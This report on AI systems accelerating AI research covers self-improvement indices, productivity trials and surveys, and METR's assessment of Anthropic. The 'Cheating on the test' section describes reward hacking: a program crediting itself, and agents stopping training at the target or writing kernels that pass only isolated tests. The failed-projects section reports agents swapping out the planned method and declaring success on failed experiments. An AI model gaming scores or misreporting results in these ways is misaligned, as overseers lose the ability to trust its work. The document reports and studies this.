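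OpenAI's self-improvement index covers debugging research systems, speeding up chip programs and training methods, running experiments and improving other models. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent in July 2026, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The rise is evidence that the newer model is better at such work, but the score is not the share of OpenAI's research that has been automated. The index also measures research skill at one moment, so it does not show whether each model speeds up work on the next.

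### Low apples and high apples

If an agent can make progress for $1,000, it is not obvious why a company can't run it a hundred times and get a hundred times the progress. Cunningham and Shetty explain this with a model of apple picking. Possible improvements are apples on a tree, and the agent is a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches. People work more slowly but can reach all of them. The share of apples left on the tree is

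h × e^(−pX − qY) + (1 − h) × e^(−pX)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, X is spending on people and Y is spending on the robot. The rates p and q measure how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the robot can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as people do (h = 0.4, p = 0.1, q = 1).

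| Units of money spent | Apples left, robot alone | Apples left, people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 65% | 82% |
| 5 | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |

The robot is ahead at first, but people catch up with it at just above five units of spending, which is its expenditure horizon. Running the robot again after that achieves almost nothing, while spending another five units on people would clear much of the tree. A company does best by using both. With five units to spend, it would put about 1.8 into the robot and the rest into people, which leaves 48 per cent of the apples on the tree.

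A flattening curve within one run therefore implies that this agent, with this harness, has found most of the improvements it can. More copies of it will not replace people. Tadepalli makes the same objection to growth models that treat all research labour as one quantity.

The flattening does not mean that AI research as a whole is running out of improvements, because a better model raises h. If the next robot can reach 70 per cent of the apples, the share left can fall from 60 to 30 per cent before the curve flattens again. Each generation of models then brings a jump in progress, and with frequent releases the jumps could look like a smooth line.

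Whether each new generation of models brings larger gains than the last depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current generation's ability. In Cunningham and Shetty's version of the loop, growth becomes explosive if each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. A flattening curve from one agent can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many improvements a more capable agent would find. Repeating the experiment with successive generations of models, each starting from the same program, would provide better evidence.

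The results so far fit fairly well with the view that AI systems mostly find the easy improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which made training roughly 11 per cent more efficient. These were real improvements that Karpathy had missed, but many were adjustments to existing settings. In the NanoGPT contest, two changes by AI systems cut training time by about 1 per cent each, while Muon, a new optimiser invented by people, cut it by 21 per cent and was later used to train models with up to a trillion parameters.

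One exception is TTT-Discover, a system that wrote a kernel for protein-structure prediction that ran more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The expert engineers who set the task said the system used a similar strategy to the best humans but carried it out better.

The model leaves out the important effect that a human discovery can have in opening up new improvements for agents to find. It also only loosely indicates how far agents can reach. Cunningham and Shetty put agents' contribution to a well-studied problem, as of March 2026, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

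### Failed projects

All of these problems come with a score. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) instead asked AI systems to take machine-learning projects from an idea to a finished paper. One set of agents combined published papers into new ideas, wrote hypotheses and planned experiments, which the coding agent Claude Code carried out. People chose four ideas to pursue after asking the researchers who wrote the original papers whether the ideas were feasible.

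Three of the four projects failed. In one, the agent was meant to combine two advanced planning methods. Training ran into time limits after only 1 per cent of its steps, and the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one. The code then ran, but it no longer tested the idea. In other cases, agents ignored instructions and used outdated software that appeared in their training data, lost track of earlier decisions, or declared success when an experiment had plainly failed.

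The fourth project found that a plausible method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training does not work well. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted, out of 254 submissions, at a conference for research with AI systems as first authors. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well avoid the technical errors. Trehan and Chopra also observed that the models chose experiments poorly, which is harder to fix through training because no program can score those choices.

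### Cheating on the test

A self-improving system can also raise its score without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. An early case was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and revise its own rules. Huxiu recounts that whenever another rule found something useful, one rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, and its rating rose almost to the maximum.

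The agents in METR's contest found subtler shortcuts. Some of their changes stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target, or froze part of the network just before that point. Such changes save time only for that exact target, and the maintainer would have rejected them.

Weco measured reward hacking using kernels that agents had written to run fast in an isolated test. It counted a kernel as a hack if it lost more than half of its speed-up in a real training program or crashed there. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last, although the outer loop never selected for less reward hacking. The human-built agent's rate was 39 per cent.

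Hidden tests probably helped, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had a higher visible score than the best existing agent but a lower hidden score. A system that relied on the visible score would have kept and built on them.

One of the scoring programs in Weco's hidden test marked every case as failed whenever a single case crashed, and the final agent contained a patch for this. The patch was legitimate, but it may have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher, so the results on outside benchmarks are stronger evidence than the grade.

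### What it costs to check an improvement

Testing every candidate takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that agents processed while working through a series of software tasks and improving their harness or skills. They call the tokens used for improvement the RSI tax. For three elaborate methods, this tax exceeded the number of tokens used on the tasks in every setting. The 75 to 94 per cent share for verification mentioned earlier comes from these three methods.

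Verification mostly meant repeatedly rerunning agents on tasks they had already done. In one setting, the EvoSkill method used 497 million tokens to re-test its older versions, compared with 182 million on all 89 new tasks.

The researchers compared these methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, a model reviewed the recent failures and revised about a page of notes for the agent to read next time, without running any tests. The agent with notes was at least as accurate as the other three in every setting and used 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens on average. It was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than an agent that never changed and used 3.6 per cent more tokens.

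These series had at most 89 tasks, which left little time for an improvement to save as many tokens as it had used. In one setting, the method Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvements and then about 30 million fewer than the agent with notes to do the tasks. If it had stopped improving and kept that advantage, it would have broken even after about 1,700 tasks. An AI company that uses an agent millions of times could easily recover those tokens. The result is a bigger problem for a self-improvement loop that must verify a new version in every round, because the overhead then recurs each time.

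Researchers are trying to reduce the amount of testing that self-improving agents need. ELITE, a coding agent from November 2026, generates several variants of itself, reads their code and merges the compatible parts without scoring the variants on tasks. Huxiu reports that it rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent but took almost nine times as long.

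## How much AI speeds up individual researchers

In most self-improvement experiments, AI agents work alone, but at AI companies people direct them. The pace of research there depends on *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a person's output. Measuring uplift requires knowing how much the same person would have done without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Randomised trials, surveys and counts of code have produced very different estimates.

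### Trials with and without AI

In summer 2024, Google had 96 of its engineers do the same complex task, some with AI features. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI cut time on the task by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. But a set task may not resemble an engineer's ordinary work.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) used real work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, so that decision could not affect how the tasks were defined. When AI was allowed,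 most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40 per cent.

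Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for answers, checked them and sat idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where experts need the least help. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to smaller or less familiar projects, or to later models. The result is now out of date as a measure of uplift, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup developers thought they got and the measured effect is a reason to doubt any survey that relies on people's own estimates.

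METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to save time, although neither group's result ruled out a small slowdown.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, summer 2024 | 96 | 21% less | Wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
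| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The second trial probably missed much of the speedup from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If developers submit only tasks that AI does not speed up, the trial will find no uplift, even if AI makes their other work much faster.

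METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took. METR concluded that the measured savings were probably a lower bound and only very weak evidence of the true savings. It thought the missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the error, but those developers may have included the heaviest users of AI. As AI becomes more useful, measuring its effect will matter more, but fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial will be harder to run.

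### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. One question, for example, was how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When it asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median was 3 times.

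On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

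AI company staff report larger effects. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says its technical staff estimated, on average, that they were about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. According to METR, the estimate came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

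Anthropic's earlier polls had fewer than 20 respondents each. For Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median speedup of 2 times and a mean of over 3, according to comments by the AI evaluation researcher Hjalmar Wijk that the forum user wunan reposted. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and also considered the staff survey in it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

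### Why people overestimate their uplift

Part of the problem is that people change what they work on when some tasks become easier. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

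A day's work from before AI would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. A day's work with AI would have taken 12 hours without it, an uplift of 1.5. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41. The three measures differ more when AI has a larger effect on one kind of work. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

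| Effect of AI on code changes | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |

Someone who asks how long today's work would have taken without AI is estimating uplift on new tasks, which is the highest of the three. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work. The week's work would then have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, even if the website has almost no value.

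The developers in the first trial had chosen their tasks beforehand, so changing tasks can't explain their mistake. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

Estimates based on records of work don't rely on people's memory, but they can still be skewed if AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues' sessions with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work. The researcher divided this estimate by the time the colleagues had spent and got ratios from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

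METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on uplift. The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the transcripts leave out all work done without Claude Code. A researcher who codes four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has an overall ratio of only 2.5. In a small sample of one colleague's work, nearly half of the estimated time without AI came from tasks the person would otherwise have skipped. However, the colleague with the highest ratio kept more than two agents running at once on average, which METR's trials were not designed to measure.

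### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa examined what this implies about their research. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI did not speed up the rest of their work. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest way of combining the two kinds of work, their overall productivity rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

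That answer changes little if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers move most of their time to other work as coding gets faster. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and uplift would be 2.75. If the two are easy to substitute (σ = 3), researchers code almost all day, so AI would need to make each hour of coding only 4.2 times as productive, and uplift would be about 3.1.

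These results assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Both assumptions may be false. AI tends to write more lines of code to do the same thing. Data from ten of the developers in the first METR trial suggest that they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and uplift falls to about 2.1.

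Researchers also use AI to write code they barely need. Kwa mentions a tool at METR that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Researchers may also write more code than they should because coding has become fun. If the new code were 1.5 times as wordy and half of it were worthless, useful code would have grown only 2.7-fold, which would mean an uplift of 1.6.

Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree. He argues that wordy AI code can't explain most of the rise in code per person, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI help with other work would raise the total uplift further. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's simplest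 estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A laboratory whose researchers work four times faster does not progress four times faster, because its chips can't run four times as many experiments. Anthropic estimates that the productivity gains its staff report less than double its overall rate of progress. It adds that several research contributions by Mythos Preview turned out to be smaller than staff first reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

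In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt sets out a way to convert uplift into progress. He defines a fourfold uplift as being as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings, but without AI. This is worth more than having four times as many employees, who would duplicate some work. His formula is:

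software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, a fourfold uplift makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast. AI progress comes from both better software and larger training runs. Greenblatt puts software's share at two thirds, so total progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. If the share were half, total progress would be about 1.6 times as fast (0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5).

| Uplift | Speed of software progress | Total, if software is two thirds of progress | Total, if software is half |
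|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The lowest uplift in the table is Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview. He also considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold uplift makes total progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, if software's share is two thirds. The formula gives the speed at one moment, before the faster pace uses up the easier ideas.

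Anthropic appears to use a much more pessimistic conversion from individual uplift to overall progress. Its staff reported a fourfold uplift, and it estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research estimates about 5.3-fold. If progress is proportional to uplift raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of only about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by just 30 per cent. Anthropic has not published how it made this estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether it expects computing power to limit progress more than Redwood does or doubts that staff meant a true fourfold gain.

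### Whether each better model adds enough

Even a large uplift may speed up progress only once. Acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in capability adds enough further research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much is enough by putting numbers into the loop condition, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

They set the return to research at 1 because they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They based the growth in effort on staff and chips, each of which has roughly tripled every year. They left out the chips used to run AI researchers because they lacked data. Their estimate of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of training compute equals about 0.065 points for each 1 per cent increase. They assumed that better algorithms help as much as extra chips, whatever the size of the training run.

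One ECI point therefore corresponds to about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort has to rise as fast as efficiency to keep progress at a steady rate, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent:

required rise = 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

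To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Partly because of METR's first trial, they assumed that the older model gave no uplift. For current uplift, they used the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required more than a ninefold uplift.

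The 9 per cent figure is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and his co-authors think staff very likely overstated their uplift. The calculation also treats a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although research depends on chips as well. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5 per cent per point. A twofold uplift, the top of the range in METR's survey, would give between 2 and 4 per cent per point. The survey figure also came from users of Mythos Preview, while the ECI score is for Opus 4.8.

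The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain and could be too high. It depends on the return to research, which depends on how fast algorithms have improved.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, if research effort triples | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and his colleagues used a 2024 estimate of threefold yearly gains, which covers only pretraining. The threshold would almost equal the 9 per cent estimate at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found for finished models, and it would be lower at a tenfold rate. However, counting AI's own help as research effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

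The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which did little for them. If uplift had risen from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the recent rise would be about 18 per cent per point, above the threshold.

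The code figures give some support to this view. By Kwa's simplest formula, uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.6 to 2.8 in the first half of 2026. The workers in METR's survey, however, expected growth to slow. Their estimates imply a rise of about 54 per cent in the year to March 2026 and 25 per cent in the following year.

A trial that assigned researchers to different models at random could measure the effect of capability directly, but the models would need to be several ECI points apart. With models one point apart, a gain of 9 per cent would be hard to distinguish from one of 15 per cent in a trial like METR's second one, where the interval for new developers was 24 percentage points wide. Over four points, the same rates would compound to gains of about 41 and 75 per cent.

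## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Trials and surveys measure how much AI helps individual researchers. A company can also directly measure how fast its own models improve. It has scores for models it never releases, records of who wrote which code, and the dates when staff began using each new model. During 2026, Anthropic published some of this information and let METR examine much more.

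### What the companies have published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares successive Claude models on several kinds of research work. The last row of the table comes from figures the company released in September 2026.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | What did the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Code records |
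| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) | A timer and fixed checks |
| Picks a better next step than the researcher did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A Claude model |
| Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | A Claude model |

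The training-program test is the easiest to trust, because its result is a measured running time. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. But people set the goal and how to score it in advance, so the test doesn't measure judgement in choosing a problem.

The next-step test comes closer to measuring that judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The sample contains only moments when the researcher had room to do better, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise over five months is more informative, although with 129 cases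 each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

Claude agents also ran a whole safety project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

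*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the September figure. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated the task on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works alone). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude did not reach level 5 on any task, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work.

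The index is hard to convert into speed. If the 26 per cent no longer took any time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the real gain could be larger. The steep rise since February may partly come from the cut-off for "leading". If that cut-off were 75 per cent of the effort, and Claude's share rose evenly from 50 to 80 per cent on every task, the index would stay at zero for most of that time and then jump to 100. This is a reason for caution about Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, that research at Anthropic could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

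In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading laboratories had disclosed in the same week that AI was increasingly building its own next version. OpenAI denied that month that fully autonomous RSI was happening, but it could still have an automated intern, because interns work under supervision. There is no agreed test for when a system counts as an intern, so reaching the milestone would be weak evidence about the pace of research. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models is easier to interpret, though it measures how much the company uses AI and not how much it benefits.

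Both companies have a stake in these numbers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid self-improvement supports that call. OpenAI also depends on investors, and it chose the tasks and weights in its self-improvement index.

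Anthropic has a reason to prefer lower numbers too. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, includes a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, it said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that it had plausibly passed that factor, although it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. In an earlier risk report, METR had found that Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

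### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check on these claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited the review. METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR's work lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs, figures for training compute and staffing, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also turned down some of its data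 requests.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis affect the estimate as much.

| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
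|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analyses under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Stretching one end of the scale changes the ratio of two slopes, although changing the scale's zero or unit does not. Suppose a model line gains 15 points in one year and 28 in the next. If the index spaces the hardest tasks too far apart, the second gain may be worth only 17 of the earlier points, which would reduce the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.1.

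The measured acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the change in slope. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists three possible break points, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, because so few models come after the break that one strong result determines the slope.

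Several internal models that came after Mythos Preview strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. As Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that progress then continued at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, came out after Mythos Preview but scored only about a point above the old trend. Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

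METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", those with clear instructions and a gradable answer. Companies can also train models most easily on these tasks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. EconoTimes adds that overfitting to the benchmarks or a slow stretch at Anthropic before October 2025 could have inflated the estimate. Too few tasks are hard enough for the newest models, which widens the uncertainty at the point where the slope changes. METR's next update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that the relevant abilities were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

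### How much METR attributes to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, a subjective estimate with wide uncertainty and no decisive evidence behind it. If the pace doubled, AI would be adding progress equal to 0.8 times the old pace. If the pace instead rose to 1.3 or 3 times its old level, METR's lower and upper values, AI would be adding about a quarter of the old pace or 1.6 times it.

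Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip many experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up 12 times on average in October, up from 4 times in March. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had hardly deliberated and people have a poor record of estimating their own uplift.

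AI was still mainly helping people rather than replacing them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI did not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the main stages of model training, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some areas. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal to the dispute over RSI, but Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR examined experiment compute or human judgement.

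Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Radar Digital, the redacted material included detailed estimates of AI's contribution, data on algorithmic improvements, measurements taken during training and projections for future models. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published figure of 1.9 is therefore one part of a case that readers mostly have to take on trust, and they cannot check the 80 per cent figure at all.

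In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, because their work passes through two stages before it leads to a better model.

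In effect, Cotra runs Greenblatt's conversion from uplift to progress backwards. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress:

algorithms' share × their speed-up + compute's share = 2

Algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast if they used to account for two thirds of progress, or three times as fast if they accounted for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and about AI's share of it.

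Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight in producing algorithms. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, the uplift to researchers' labour must therefore be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times implies an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The last step accounts for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a company needs ever more research effort to hold the new pace. Hiring at the old rate cannot provide that effort, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of faster progress is around 10, though it could plausibly be substantially more or less.

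Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both numbers are so imprecise. The last step is especially sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose that algorithms used to improve fourfold a year and now improve 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 32-fold a year. The uplift needed at the start is about 6. After three months it is about 10 if the return to research, r, is 2, and about 18 if r is 1. After a full year it is 50 if r is 2 and 400 if r is 1.

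Nobody at Anthropic reports an average uplift of 50. If the pace doubled in October 2025, AI labour alone is unlikely to have sustained that pace for a year unless r is very high. A sustained doubling is easier to explain if, as METR believes, other causes produced much of the speedup at first and AI took over gradually, or if researchers also got more chips for their experiments.

In July, Kwa guessed that Anthropic's research and development would run at twice its normal speed once uplift reached about 3.5, and that this could happen within the next year or so. Cotra's figure of 10 is much higher, partly because it is the uplift needed to double the growth of capability, not just the speed of research. Some of that growth comes from training compute, which researchers do not speed up.

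If the acceleration compounds, Cotra finds that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, and its speed doubles again after each gain that used to take a year. The first gain then takes six months, the second three months, the third one and a half months, and so on, so all of them fit into one year.

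The whole example depends on the pace continuing to double. METR's data contain one change of pace, and the extrapolation holds only if each later gain in capability has at least as large an effect as the gains that caused that change.

### The part played by experiment compute

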